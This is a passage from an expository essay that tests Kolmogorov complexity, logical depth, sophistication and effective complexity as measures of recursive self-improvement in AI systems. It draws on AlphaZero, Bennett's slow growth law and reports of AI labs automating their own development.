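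Mahoney's definition also sets a very low standard for improvement. If the score is the number printed and version k prints k × t, each version beats the one before it forever, although only a multiplier has changed. In a message that Denis (2008) quotes in *A model of RSI*, Mahoney accepts that under the paper's definitions, a self-rewriting program is no different from an ordinary program whose answers improve with more time. The slow growth of K therefore does not limit how good the answers become.

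### The false step

*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes a stronger version of the argument from a Twitter user called Anton, who concludes that recursive self-improvement is impossible. Anton takes intelligence to be the ability to predict the world. On this view, a more intelligent program expresses more of the world's complexity, so it must have a higher K. To improve itself, a program would have to output a program with a higher K than its own, which Anton argues it cannot do.

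The last step is true up to a constant, but the claim that a better predictor must have a higher K is false. *Contra Anton* points out that a short program can specify an ideal reasoner, while a description of a flawed reasoner must also include its particular mistakes. A flawed reasoner can therefore have almost any K, however high, and still predict worse than the short program.

A commenter there gives the example of a ball thrown on the Moon. One program stores a hundred measured points on the ball's path and draws straight lines between them. Another stores the ball's starting position, its velocity and the strength of lunar gravity, and computes a parabola. The second program is shorter and predicts better. The commenter adds that a program could contain several megabytes of false data, which would raise its K and spoil its predictions.

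Other commenters suggest a more charitable reading, in which the first program is already the shortest that predicts as well as it does. Any better predictor must then have at least the same K. Even then there is no contradiction, because the successor's K can equal the first program's or exceed it by the constant that a rewrite may add. A program written by people is also unlikely to be the shortest at its level of predictive ability.

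A theorem supports part of Anton's claim. Legg proved that a predictor needs about n bits to learn every sequence of complexity up to n. A similar proof shows that a program needs about n bits to tell whether each program of up to n bits halts. These theorems set a minimum number of bits for a certain kind of power, but they don't imply that adding bits to a program gives it more of that power, or that a program with few bits is near the limit of what it could do.

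An AI system can also improve without any change to its software, and therefore without any change in its K. Hall calculates that ten years after human-level AI arrives, hardware of the same cost would run the same program a thousand times as fast. The program could then read a book in one second and take a college course in ten minutes.

### A civilisation in 400 bits

In *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, makes the general case against using K here. He accepts that, leaving the logarithmic term aside, a closed system can't raise its K, but he denies that this limits its intelligence.

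The essay gives the example of a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms, an estimate of how many creatures have ever lived on Earth. After a fixed number of generations, it prints the organism with the highest score. However intricate that organism is, its K is no greater than the program's. A few million random changes to the simulation would raise K sharply. Purposeful changes would raise it less, because a description could give the purpose instead of listing the changes. Yudkowsky writes that "swallowing a bucket of random bits" also raises K, without teaching anyone mathematics.

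In another example, a 400-bit program simulates a universe in which life evolves, invents science and eventually builds a civilisation of superintelligences spread over many galaxies. Taken together, everything that civilisation ever learns has a K of about 400 bits. The person who wrote the program has a far higher K. A single mind inside the civilisation may also have a far higher K than the whole, because a description of that mind must include its location in the simulated universe.

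Nobody has written such a program, and the figure of 400 is only an illustration. But the example relies only on the definition of K, and it shows that K puts no useful limit on what a short program can become if it runs for long enough.

Yudkowsky argues that a mind can become better at mathematics without contact with the world. He says a closed system with unlimited memory could simulate every sensory experience it might have, along with its own reactions, without raising its Kolmogorov complexity, so it could find in a simulation any brilliant proof it might have met outside. He accepts that a closed mind should never be able to work out the longest that any halting 100-state Turing machine can run. This limit is real, but an AI system could surpass people at everything they do without overcoming it.

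### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero shows in practice how much a system can gain with almost no information from outside. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero's neural network learned only from games it played against itself.

The network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the result, v. A search then explores possible continuations. It favours moves that it has seldom tried and that the network rates as likely and good. The number of times the search has tried each move gives a better set of probabilities, π. At the end of the game, the rules give the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

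l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts. The second penalises the network for giving low probabilities to moves the search ranked highly, and the third keeps the weights small. The improved network guides the search in later games, which produce better training data.

Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each of three games, for 700,000 steps each. They used 5,000 specialised processors to generate games and 64 more to train the networks. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after four hours. In shogi, or Japanese chess, it overtook the champion program Elmo in under two. The fully trained versions then played matches of 100 games, with a minute for each move:

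| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, trained for three days | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million, so it did not win by searching more. It also discovered on its own the twelve openings people play most often.

Suppose a rerun is closed because a deterministic generator supplies the random numbers and every operation happens in a fixed order. Suppose also that its code, rules, settings and seed (the number that starts the generator) come to ten million bits, and that the finished weights fill a file of several hundred million bits. Training stops at step 700,000, a number that takes about 28 bits to encode. K of the finished network is then at most 10,000,028 bits, plus a constant. Training has turned random play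 into superhuman play, but the only new information in the network is that step number.

AlphaZero is also a counterexample to an argument against self-improvement that doesn't involve Kolmogorov complexity. In Yampolskiy's version, a program can't solve some problem, then modifies itself and solves it. Because the program made the modification itself, it could solve the problem all along, which is a contradiction. By this reasoning, the untrained AlphaZero could already beat Stockfish. That is true only in the sense that it could win if it had several hours and thousands of processors to train with before its first move. Yudkowsky compares such arguments to inferring that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist.

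AlphaZero is a limited model for recursive self-improvement. It changed its weights but never its learning algorithm, which people had written. Its skill was also narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Games also have a perfect built-in test of success. AlphaZero refutes the general claim that closed improvement must be small, but it doesn't show that a closed system could improve at tasks where success depends on unknown facts about the world.

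### Bits from outside

An open system can raise its K by up to the amount of information it takes in. McCabe cites the theorem that K of a program's output is at most K of the program plus K of its input, plus a constant. McCabe adds that the input to any real device is so complex that this limit hardly matters in practice. The system's size also limits its K. A network with 100 billion 16-bit weights can't have a K much above 1.6 trillion bits, whatever its training data.

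But a rise in K shows only that information came in. A system that saves a gigabyte of noise from a physical source raises its K by about eight billion bits without learning anything.

It might seem fairer to ask how much information the system contains beyond what its designers already have. The conditional form of K measures this. Suppose the developers keep a full training record: the code, the data, the random seed and the exact order of operations. Then

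K(weights | training record) ≈ 0

because "run the training again" is a complete description of the weights. (K takes no account of the computation this would need.)

To be exact, the record must include the order of operations, because computers round their results and the order can change the answer. In arithmetic that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Thousands of processors working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and the resulting differences can grow during training.

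Developers could reproduce a network's weights from a perfect record and still not know why the network makes a particular decision, or what it will do in a situation they haven't tried. If they lost only a 64-bit seed from that record, the conditional complexity of the weights would rise to at most 64 bits, plus a constant. If they lost the training data as well, it might rise by trillions of bits. Neither loss would reduce their understanding of the network's decisions.

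Mahoney's 2008 list makes the same confusion but reaches an optimistic conclusion. It estimates the human genome at about 10⁷ bits and an adult's learned knowledge at about 10⁹, and infers that cognitive limits don't prevent people from understanding their own code. A person could certainly store ten million bits, but might still be unable to work out from them how a brain thinks.

### How closed AI development is in 2026

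The leading laboratories now automate much of their own work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its production codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits in February 2025. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* (2026) adds that a typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although the company said that AI could not yet design and develop its successor by itself. In November, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in Google DeepMind's growing capabilities. In this context, the term meant AI systems that help scientists design, train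 and debug the next ones.

It is harder to say how much faster this makes research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR warns that staff surveys on such questions are hard to calibrate, and that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

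All of this self-improvement draws on outside information. Engineers choose goals and reject changes, and new data and experimental results keep coming in. Outside information would still enter under full automation if the AI systems read new text and took measurements. The log n bound for closed self-improvement therefore doesn't limit the K of the systems that these laboratories build. The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure new information, because the model, its instructions and its random numbers determine that code.

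### How the five objects score

For the five test objects, K gives these results:

| Object | Kolmogorov complexity |
|---|---|
| File of random weights | Almost certainly close to the full length of the file |
| Lookup table of memorised data | The length of the shortest description of its contents, which is large for a long list of unrelated facts |
| Short program that tries every program | A few thousand bits at most in a compact language |
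| End of the hash chain | At most the length of the final output, perhaps 256 bits, plus a constant |
| Self-play network | At most the length of its code, rules and seed, plus the step count and a constant, if the run was closed |

The random file has the highest Kolmogorov complexity, though it contains nothing to understand. The lookup table scores high only because it holds so much data. The program that tries every program scores very low despite its generality. The score doesn't reflect the work of a trillion hash computations, because anyone can describe the result by writing out its 256 bits, as they could with 256 coin tosses.

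The self-play network's Kolmogorov complexity, K, depends on where its random numbers came from. If a short seed generated them, K may be a small fraction of the file's length. If they came from a physical source, much of that randomness may remain in the weights, and K could be hundreds of millions of bits higher. The two networks could play equally well, and their designers would find them equally hard to understand.

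## Logical depth: measuring the work behind an object

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it doesn't count AlphaZero's training or a trillion hash computations. According to Bédard's *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020), Kolmogorov ended the paper in which he defined K by remarking that the short programs for some very simple objects produce them only after a "thoroughly unreal duration". Kolmogorov intended to study these objects but published nothing more on the subject.

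Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, published a measure of that duration called logical depth in 1988. He wanted to say what makes a message valuable. A record of coin tosses contains a lot of information, but few people would pay for it. An almanac of the positions of the Moon and planets for every day of a century contains no more information than the equations and starting positions used to calculate it, but people buy it because it spares them the calculation. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) quotes his proposal: "We propose depth as a formal measure of value."

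A trained network is more like the almanac than the coin tosses. Its makers could delete it and train it again from the code, data and seed, but they would have to repeat all the computation.

### Which programs count

The logical depth of a string x at significance level c is the running time of the fastest program for x that is at most c bits longer than the shortest:

depth(x, c) = min { time(p) : U(p) = x and |p| ≤ K(x) + c }

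Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, use this version, which is simpler than the one Bennett settled on.

Without the limit on length, every string would be shallow, because a program can always contain the string and print it. But counting only the shortest program would also be a mistake. Suppose the shortest program for x runs for a trillion years, and another program, one bit longer, prints x in a second. Then x could easily have come from a quick process, because a one-bit difference in length is only weak evidence against it.

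In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett explains why bits measure evidence here by imagining a monkey that types random bits into a computer. Each extra bit halves the chance that the monkey types a particular program, so a program 100 bits longer is 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely. Bennett calls an object x "t deep with b bits confidence" if programs that finish within t steps contribute less than one part in 2ᵇ of the monkey's chance of producing x. A quick origin for x is then less believable than a fair coin landing tails b times in a row.

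A million coin tosses are shallow, because a program that contains them is about as short as any other and runs fast. A million zeros are shallow too, since a short loop prints them quickly. A deep string has a short description, but producing the string from it takes a long time. In a passage quoted in *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023), Bennett calls such a structure "superficially random but subtly redundant". Bennett's example is the second million digits of π. A small program can compute π, throw away the first million digits and print the next million. Nobody knows a program that is both small and much faster, though nobody has proved that none exists.

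An object can be old without being deep. Bennett points out that a rock's isotopes may show its age, but the rock is shallow if a computer can simulate the ageing quickly. Similarly, a program that has only counted for a century holds just a large number, which another program can write down at once.

Running times also differ between machines. In Bennett's example, one universal machine might need t² + 4t + 23 steps for a computation that another finishes in t steps, so only large differences in depth mean much.

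### The slow growth law

The main theorem about depth is the slow growth law. Bennett's 2012 blog post *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* states that a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and that a fast random process can do so only with low probability. For example, a sterile bottle of nutrients does not suddenly fill with bacteria. A single bacterium can soon fill the bottle with descendants, but this adds hardly any depth because the descendants are copies of something already deep.

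The proof is easiest with Bennett's preferred version of the definition, in which x is deeper than t at significance s if every program that prints x within t steps can itself be compressed by more than s bits. Intuitively, a fast program for a deep object must contain details that a slower program would compute.

1. Suppose a program q turns x into y in r steps. Let p be any program that prints x within t steps.
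2. Running p and then q prints y in about t + r steps.
3. Suppose y is deeper than t + r at some significance s. Then the combined program, p followed by q, can be compressed by more than s bits.
4. Anyone who unpacks the compressed version can cut off q and keep p. So p has a description shorter than |p| + |q| − s, plus a constant.
5. This holds for every program that prints x within t steps. So x was already deeper than t, at a significance of s − |q| minus a constant.

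The process can therefore add no more depth than the r steps it took, apart from a small loss of significance. The loss depends on the length of q because a long enough q could contain y and print it.

If the process also tosses coins, the results become part of the combined program. The chance that a run of coin tosses can be compressed by k bits is about one in 2ᵏ, so the tosses rarely supply the missing redundancy. *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (Bienvenu and Porter, 2024) gives a short proof of the law for infinite sequences and treats it as central to the study of depth.

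The law also explains how two shallow objects can be deep together. Suppose a company encrypts a deep network by combining each of its bits with one bit of a random key. The encrypted file and the key each look like coin tosses, so each is almost certainly shallow. But anyone with both can recover the network quickly, so the pair must be deep. Bennett uses the same construction to show this.

Under this law, a closed self-improving system can gain much depth only through long computation. Suppose the first version, P₁, is shallow. The millionth version can be described by P₁ and about 28.5 more bits, which specify the number of rewrites. Its depth therefore can't exceed the time it takes to print P₁ and run all the rewrites, at a significance level about 28.5 bits higher, plus a constant. Its K can hardly rise, but its depth can rise enormously if the rewrites take enough computation. A rewrite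 that changes only a version number adds almost no depth.

### The case for depth

Logical depth fits a common complaint about AI systems, that their designers wrote the training procedure but did not foresee what it would produce. Before AlphaZero's training run began, its designers had the rules, the training code and the settings, and lacked only the result of the computation. No measure of information alone can capture this gap, because in a run with no outside input, the rules, code and settings already determine the finished network.

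Depth also gives "outgrowing" a threshold. Suppose a network's depth is 10²⁰ steps at a significance level of a million bits. Someone who performed one step every second for eighty years would complete about 2.5 billion steps, so they would need 40 billion lifetimes to compute the network from any description within a million bits of the shortest. To finish sooner, they would need a description more than a million bits longer than the shortest that already contained some of the results.

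*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) builds a theory of capability on this idea. Simple programs can produce complex-looking outputs, which have low K but can have high depth. Learning makes deep achievements shallow by saving the products of earlier work. A chess novice has to calculate at length to understand a position that an expert grasps almost immediately. Sunehag uses "acquisition depth" to mean the depth of the task of obtaining a required capability.

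Sunehag's criterion for recursive self-improvement requires more than growing logical depth. Each system must help build a successor that can make an equally large further gain with less work, or a larger gain with the same resources. A system that gets deeper only because it has run longer doesn't meet this criterion.

Stephen Wolfram's computational irreducibility is closely related to depth, but it is a property of a whole process rather than of one object. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) call a process irreducible, roughly, if no general method can reach its nth state without following nearly the same path as a simulation. A process that gives a yes or no for each n may be irreducible, but each answer is a single bit and therefore shallow. Some features of an irreducible process may also be predictable. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) gives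 the example of air, whose molecules follow chaotic paths even though its pressure, volume and temperature obey a simple law.

### Useless work

A vast amount of computation can also produce nothing useful, as in the hash chain, where a trillion computations yield one short, uninformative string. Suppose the string is 256 bits long and the hash function's own code doesn't count toward program length. The instruction "repeat this a trillion times" might then take under 100 bits to write, while printing the string directly takes about 256. So at a significance level of 100 bits, and provided that the chain has no shortcut, the string's depth is about a trillion hash computations.

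The hash function's code must not count toward the program's length, because it may take thousands of bits. If it did count, the shortest program for the output would probably just print the 256 bits, making the output shallow. Keeping the last thousand outputs instead of one avoids this problem, since every short program for a string that long needs the code anyway.

Raising the significance level does not rescue depth as a measure, because it rules out a single chain of useless work but not a large set of chains. A program for the last thousand outputs of one chain can store the first of them and compute the rest quickly. It is at most about 256 bits longer than the program that runs the whole chain, so at any higher significance level the chain is no longer deep. A self-play network might stay deep even at a level of millions of bits, if a quick program for it would have to store millions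 of bits of what it learned. But suppose a computer runs a million separate chains, starting from the numbers one to a million, and keeps the end of each. Its output would also stay deep at that level, because a quick program would have to store nearly all of the 256 million bits, even though the work is as useless as before.

A better reply is that usefulness requires depth, though depth doesn't guarantee it. Juedes, Lathrop and Lutz prove a version of this for infinite sequences of bits in *Computational Depth and Reducibility*. They call a sequence weakly useful if access to it lets a computer solve a non-negligible share of all decidable problems within one computable time limit. An example is the sequence whose nth bit records whether the nth program halts. Its first n bits contain only about log n bits of information, yet it helps with every decidable problem. A random sequence contains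 far more information but helps only with problems that a computer that flips coins could already solve about as fast.

Juedes, Lathrop and Lutz show that every weakly useful sequence is strongly deep. Under any computable time limit, the shortest description of a strongly deep sequence's first n bits exceeds their Kolmogorov complexity K by a number of bits that grows without bound as n increases. The theorem supports Bennett's link between depth and value, but no closed AI system can write such a sequence, because everything a closed system writes is computable and Bennett showed that no computable sequence is strongly deep. Adding random bits doesn't help, because Bienvenu and Porter prove that a computer with an endless supply of coin tosses has probability zero of producing a strongly deep sequence.

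The objection therefore holds for finite objects like trained networks. Depth counts computation steps regardless of what they achieve. However, Antunes and colleagues show that depth nearly matches sophistication, a measure of structure, when running times are converted into program lengths using the busy beaver function.

### Shortcuts nobody has found

A new algorithm can show that a seemingly deep object is shallow. Zwirn and Delahaye give examples from elementary cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells. At each step, a fixed rule sets every cell's new colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Simulating rule 158 for a million steps from a single black cell takes about a trillion cell updates. But if 1 stands for black and 0 for white, the final row is 1110 repeated 500,000 times, followed by a 1. A loop can print it in about two million steps.

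Rule 90 has a shortcut too. Nobody knows one for rule 30 or rule 110, but one may exist. Sunehag mentions Hashlife, an algorithm for the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a grid. Hashlife stores the future it works out for each block of cells and looks it up whenever the same block recurs, so long simulations with many repeated patterns take far less work than computing every step would.

The new algorithm changes people's estimate of the object's depth, not the depth itself. Bennett defined depth by the fastest near-shortest program, whether or not anyone has found it. This keeps the definition consistent but weakens the link between depth and what designers understand. If an unknown shortcut to producing a network exists, the network is shallow, but its designers still can't foresee what training will produce because they are limited to the methods they know.

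### Putting a number on a network

No program can compute logical depth in general, because its definition relies on Kolmogorov complexity. Laboratories log the amount of computation used in training, but that amount is an upper bound on depth only if the full record of the training run is almost as short as the shortest description of the weights.

Suppose the code, rules, settings and seed total ten million bits, as in the AlphaZero example, but the shortest description of the finished weights is nine million bits. At a significance level of 100 bits, the training run doesn't count, and every program that does count might take longer than training did. Compressing the record helps if it unpacks quickly, but nobody could show that the compressed record was short enough. That would require proving that K of the weights is at least several million, which Chaitin's theorem rules out for ordinary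 mathematics if Shen's estimate of its constant is right.

Physical randomness makes this problem worse. If training used trillions of random bits, the record must contain them all, so it is far longer than a weights file of several hundred million bits and can't be close to a shortest description of it. Bennett's preferred version is easier to satisfy here, because it requires only that the record itself resist compression, which random bits do. But nobody knows how far the code and any training text could be compressed.

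In principle, a finite computation can prove that x has great depth, though not that it has a high K. Anyone with a short program for x can run every program up to c bits longer for t steps. If none has printed x by then, the depth of x at significance level c is greater than t. For a description of ten million bits, however, this means trying more than 2 to the power of ten million programs.

Researchers have proposed versions of logical depth that are easier to work with. *Feasible Depth* defines one for machines with a fixed, finite memory. Random and trivial sequences are still shallow under this definition, and a slow growth law still holds. But such a machine couldn't train a large network, so this version is a poor measure of the work behind one.

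Experiments on real weights don't settle the matter either. In *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026) round a network's weights to a limited set of values and estimate the algorithmic complexity of the rounded weights. The estimate falls as networks learn and rises when they overfit, that is, fit their training data at the expense of new cases. So training leaves regularities in the weights, which is necessary for the weights to be deep. But a practical estimator finds only regularities that are quick to expose, and those don't make an object deep.

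### After the work is done

A deep answer can be easy to check. In September 2026, according to Sunehag, about 10,000 OpenAI agents used some 130 billion output tokens over 88 hours to prove that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with a smooth force applied, can develop a singularity in finite time. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so a checker can follow it without repeating the search. Depth was meant to measure the work of finding an answer, which is a different task from checking it, so great depth alone does not show that designers have lost the ability to verify a system.

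The designers also own the finished network. Bennett measures an object's value by the work its owner no longer has to do, and once training is over, the designers can copy the weights in moments. Running the network may also take little computation. Sunehag cites a transformer that was trained on a chess engine's evaluations of moves and plays strongly without searching. Given its weights, each move takes little work to compute, however much work went into producing the weights.

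People may still not understand why the network prefers that move. Sunehag makes a similar point about mathematics, where a proof found by extensive search may give mathematicians no method they can reuse on related problems. Depth measures the computation needed to produce an object from a short description. Designers who already have the object may instead need an explanation of it, and depth does not measure how long that explanation would be.

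### Depth scores for the five objects

| Object | Logical depth |
|---|---|
| File of random weights | Low: a program that contains the file prints it quickly |
| Lookup table of memorised data | Low for unrelated facts, but possibly high if the stored answers took long computations |
| Short program that tries every program | Low: the program's own text is short and quick to print, though its outputs may be deep |
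| End of the hash chain | About a trillion hash computations if the hash function comes free and has no shortcut; otherwise low |
| Self-play network | Probably high, but unproven; at most about the computation spent on training if the record is close to a shortest description |

The lookup table's logical depth depends on where its answers came from. A list of telephone numbers is shallow, but a chess endgame table, which gives the result of every position with a few pieces left, may be deep, because a short program can generate it from the rules only with a great deal of computation.

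Unlike K, logical depth ranks the self-play network above the random file, whether or not the network's random numbers came from a short seed. But it does not account for the generality of the program that tries every program, and a computer could match the network's depth by running enough hash chains, without learning to play anything.

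## Sophistication and effective complexity: measuring structure without the noise

Logical depth gives hash chains a high score because it counts computation that leaves no structure behind. A more direct approach is to describe an object as briefly as possible, separate the regularities in the description from the rest, and count only the regularities. Kolmogorov proposed this in talks in the 1970s, and in the 1980s the computer scientist Moshe Koppel called the quantity sophistication. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) quotes Koppel's informal version of the question: if an unknown source broadcasts a string, what is the least intelligence we must attribute to that source? People ask much the same question about an AI system that surprises its makers.

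### A biased coin in two parts

Semenov and his co-authors explain the idea with a coin that lands on one side twice as often as on the other. Suppose someone tosses it a million times and writes 1 for the likelier side and 0 for the other. The result has about 667,000 ones, and a description of it can have two parts:

1. The number of ones, which takes 20 bits.
2. The position of this sequence in an ordered list of all million-bit sequences with that many ones.

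The second part takes about n × H(1/3) bits, where n is the number of tosses and

H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

H(1/3) is about 0.918, so the position takes about 918,000 bits. The whole description is about 82,000 bits shorter than the sequence, and a much shorter one is very unlikely to exist. The first part records the coin's bias, which is the only regularity in the sequence, and the second part looks random to anyone who knows the first.

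A model of a string x can be any finite set S that contains x. Describing S takes K(S) bits, and specifying x's position in S takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of strings in the set. The set of all million-bit sequences is a simpler model of the coin tosses, but it doesn't capture the bias, so the position takes the full million bits. If the set contains only x, the position takes no bits, but the model takes all 918,000, including those for the random outcomes of individual tosses. Sophistication is K(S) for the simplest model S that still gives a near-shortest description of x. Semenov and colleagues quote a survey in which the example is the Mona Lisa, which such a model would describe up to the brush strokes.

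Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, compare the model to a programmer's library of reusable functions and the remaining detail to the code that calls them. A function belongs in the library only if adding it reduces the total length of the library and the code.

### Koppel's definition

Koppel used programs as models instead of sets. In the version that Antunes and colleagues use, the sophistication of x at significance level c is

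soph_c(x) = min { |p| : p is total, U(p, d) = x for some d, and |p| + |d| ≤ K(x) + c }

Here p is the model, d is the remaining detail, and a program is total if it halts on every input.

A file of coin tosses has a sophistication close to zero. The model can be a program, only a few bits long, that copies its input, with the whole file as the detail. No other description is much shorter. A million zeros also have low sophistication, because their entire description is short. *Algorithmic statistics* quotes a passage in which Koppel contrasts an object's total complexity with its "meaningful" complexity, and gives a random object as an example with the highest possible total complexity but low meaningful complexity.

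If the model did not have to be total, every string would have a low score. The model could be an interpreter, a short program that runs any program it receives, and the detail could be the shortest program for x. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that totality rules this out, because an interpreter runs forever when given a program that never halts.

Antunes and colleagues list results showing that sophistication is the same whether the models are finite sets, total programs or probability distributions, apart from a term of order log n for an n-bit string and a similar change in the significance level. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) describes a looser definition, which requires only that x be a typical member of S, meaning that no description much shorter than x's index in S can pick it out from the set. This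 allows some absurd models. If x and y are unrelated random strings, x is a typical member of the set {x, y}, although describing that set takes twice as many bits as describing x. But the looser definition gives nearly the same sophistication, because the simplest acceptable model is about the same size under both.

### Effective complexity

The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd reached a very similar measure by asking how a scientist chooses a theory. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, made their definition precise. A theory is a probability distribution E over strings. Its total information is

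Σ(E) = K(E) + H(E)

where H(E) is the entropy, roughly the average number of bits needed to specify one outcome once the theory is known. A good theory of x must meet two conditions. It must give x a probability not much below that of a typical outcome, and Σ(E) must not exceed K(x) by more than a fixed allowance. The effective complexity of x is K(E) for the simplest good theory.

For the biased coin, the theory is "a million independent tosses, each with a two-thirds chance of a 1". Stating this theory takes very few bits, although the distribution it describes has an entropy of about 918,000 bits.

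Ay and colleagues prove that an incompressible string of n bits has an effective complexity of at most about log₂ n, the number of bits needed to state its length. For a file of 400 million random bits, that is about 29 bits plus smaller terms. They also prove that for every n, some strings of n bits have an effective complexity close to n.

Their definition also lets a scientist require a theory to explain particular features. A physicist may reject any theory of the universe in which the measured value of the fine-structure constant, a basic constant of physics, is a coincidence. Such requirements can raise the score but never lower it. An AI system's designers could require a theory of its weights to explain why it plays chess well.

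### A score that jumps

A small change in the significance level can greatly change a string's sophistication. Antunes and colleagues prove that, for large enough c, raising the level from c to c plus a fixed multiple of log c lowers the sophistication of some strings by at least three quarters of their length. If c is a million, log₂ c is about 20. These strings may be very unusual, but nobody can check whether a given network is one of them by computing its sophistication. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* notes that even approximating sophistication means simultaneously finding the best model and the best way to specify the string given that model.

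Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow had proposed a remedy called coarse sophistication, which replaces the significance level with a penalty. Leaving aside some details of coding, it is

csoph(x) = min { 2|p| + |d| − K(x) : p is total and U(p, d) = x }

Coarse sophistication is the length of the model plus the number of bits by which the two-part description exceeds the shortest description. The two-part description can be longer than the shortest one, but each extra bit adds as much to the measure as a bit of model.

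The penalty also halves the highest possible score. If the model copies its input, the score of an n-bit string is about n − K(x). If the model contains all of x, the score is about K(x). At least one of these scores is at most n/2, so coarse sophistication can't be much higher than n/2. The choice of penalty is also arbitrary. Antunes and colleagues report the objection that slightly changing the penalty's weight can again change the score drastically.

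### The link to logical depth

The busy beaver function BB(k) is the longest running time of any halting program of at most k bits, and it grows faster than any computable function. Its inverse converts a running time of t steps into the length of the shortest program that halts after at least t steps. For example, a short program can count to 10³⁰, so a running time of 10³⁰ steps converts into very few bits.

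Antunes and colleagues prove that logical depth, converted in this way, equals sophistication up to terms of order log n in both the score and the significance level.

Suppose first that x has a near-shortest description with model p and detail d. Because p is total, a program can run it on every input of the same length as d and record the longest running time. This program is only slightly longer than p, and it takes at least as long as p takes to print x. So the depth of x, converted to bits, is at most about |p|.

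Suppose some near-shortest program for x is k bits long and halts within BB(l) steps, for some l no greater than k. We run all k-bit programs and all l-bit programs side by side, list the outputs of the k-bit programs in order of running time, and insert a marker whenever an l-bit program halts. The string x appears before the last marker. There are at most 2ˡ markers, so about l bits are enough to identify the stretch of the list that contains x. That stretch is the model, and the position of x within it is the detail. Specifying the position takes more bits in a long stretch, but few stretches can be long, so identifying the stretch takes fewer bits and the total stays close to k.

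According to Semenov and colleagues, Kolmogorov suggested three ways to analyse a string: how its description shortens as the time limit rises, how small a set of a given complexity can be while still containing it, and how typical it is of simple sets. Later work showed that all three give the same curve up to logarithmic terms, although nobody knows whether Kolmogorov expected this.

This link means a highly sophisticated object would be strange. If its sophistication were a million bits, its near-shortest programs would have to run longer than every halting program even slightly shorter than a million bits. Antunes and colleagues give a smaller example, a table of which programs shorter than n bits halt. For n = 30, the table has about a billion entries, yet its K is only about 30 bits plus a constant, because the number of programs that halt is enough to reconstruct it. The table has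 as much structure as its K allows, whereas a string of 30 coin tosses has about the same K but no structure. The strings with the highest sophistication encode answers about which programs halt, none of which an AI system would need to play chess or write software. These answers resemble the powerful axiom that Chaitin described and the number stored in Legg's most general predictor.

### The clock

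Totality rules out a plain interpreter as a model, but not an interpreter with a clock. This leads to a simple bound:

1. Suppose a program q prints x within t steps and is at most c bits longer than the shortest program for x.
2. Let p be a program that runs whatever program it receives for at most t steps. If that program halts in time, p prints its output. Otherwise p prints 0.
3. p halts on every input, so it is total. It consists of an interpreter and the number t.
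4. Given q as its input, p prints x. The two-part description is |p| + |q| bits long, which is at most K(x) + c + |p|.
5. So at a significance level of c + |p|, the sophistication of x is at most |p|.

The clock can be set to any number of steps above the true running time, so a round number such as 10³⁰ will do. A computer running at a billion billion steps a second would need over 30,000 years to perform that many, yet writing "10³⁰" takes only a few bits. The interpreter might take a few thousand. Any object that a computer can produce in practice from a near-shortest description therefore has a sophistication of a few thousand bits at most, at a significance level only slightly above the number of bits by which that description exceeds the shortest one.

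Effective complexity has the same weakness. Ay and colleagues show, for a broad class of strings, that if the effective complexity of x exceeds roughly log₂ K(x), the near-shortest programs for x must run for an extremely long time. This minimum running time can be a tower of powers, nⁿ with further exponents stacked n high, where n is K(x). Below this threshold, the running time can be arbitrarily short. They compare the sudden change to a phase transition, such as water freezing.

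Requiring the theory to explain a feature of x hardly helps if a program can test for that feature, because in their proof the requirement raises the threshold by at most about the length of the test. Suppose the designers of a chess network accept only theories under which every possible network wins a test match against Stockfish. The clock model can meet this requirement by playing the match and discarding every network that loses. It then has to include the code for the match, but no information about how the network wins.

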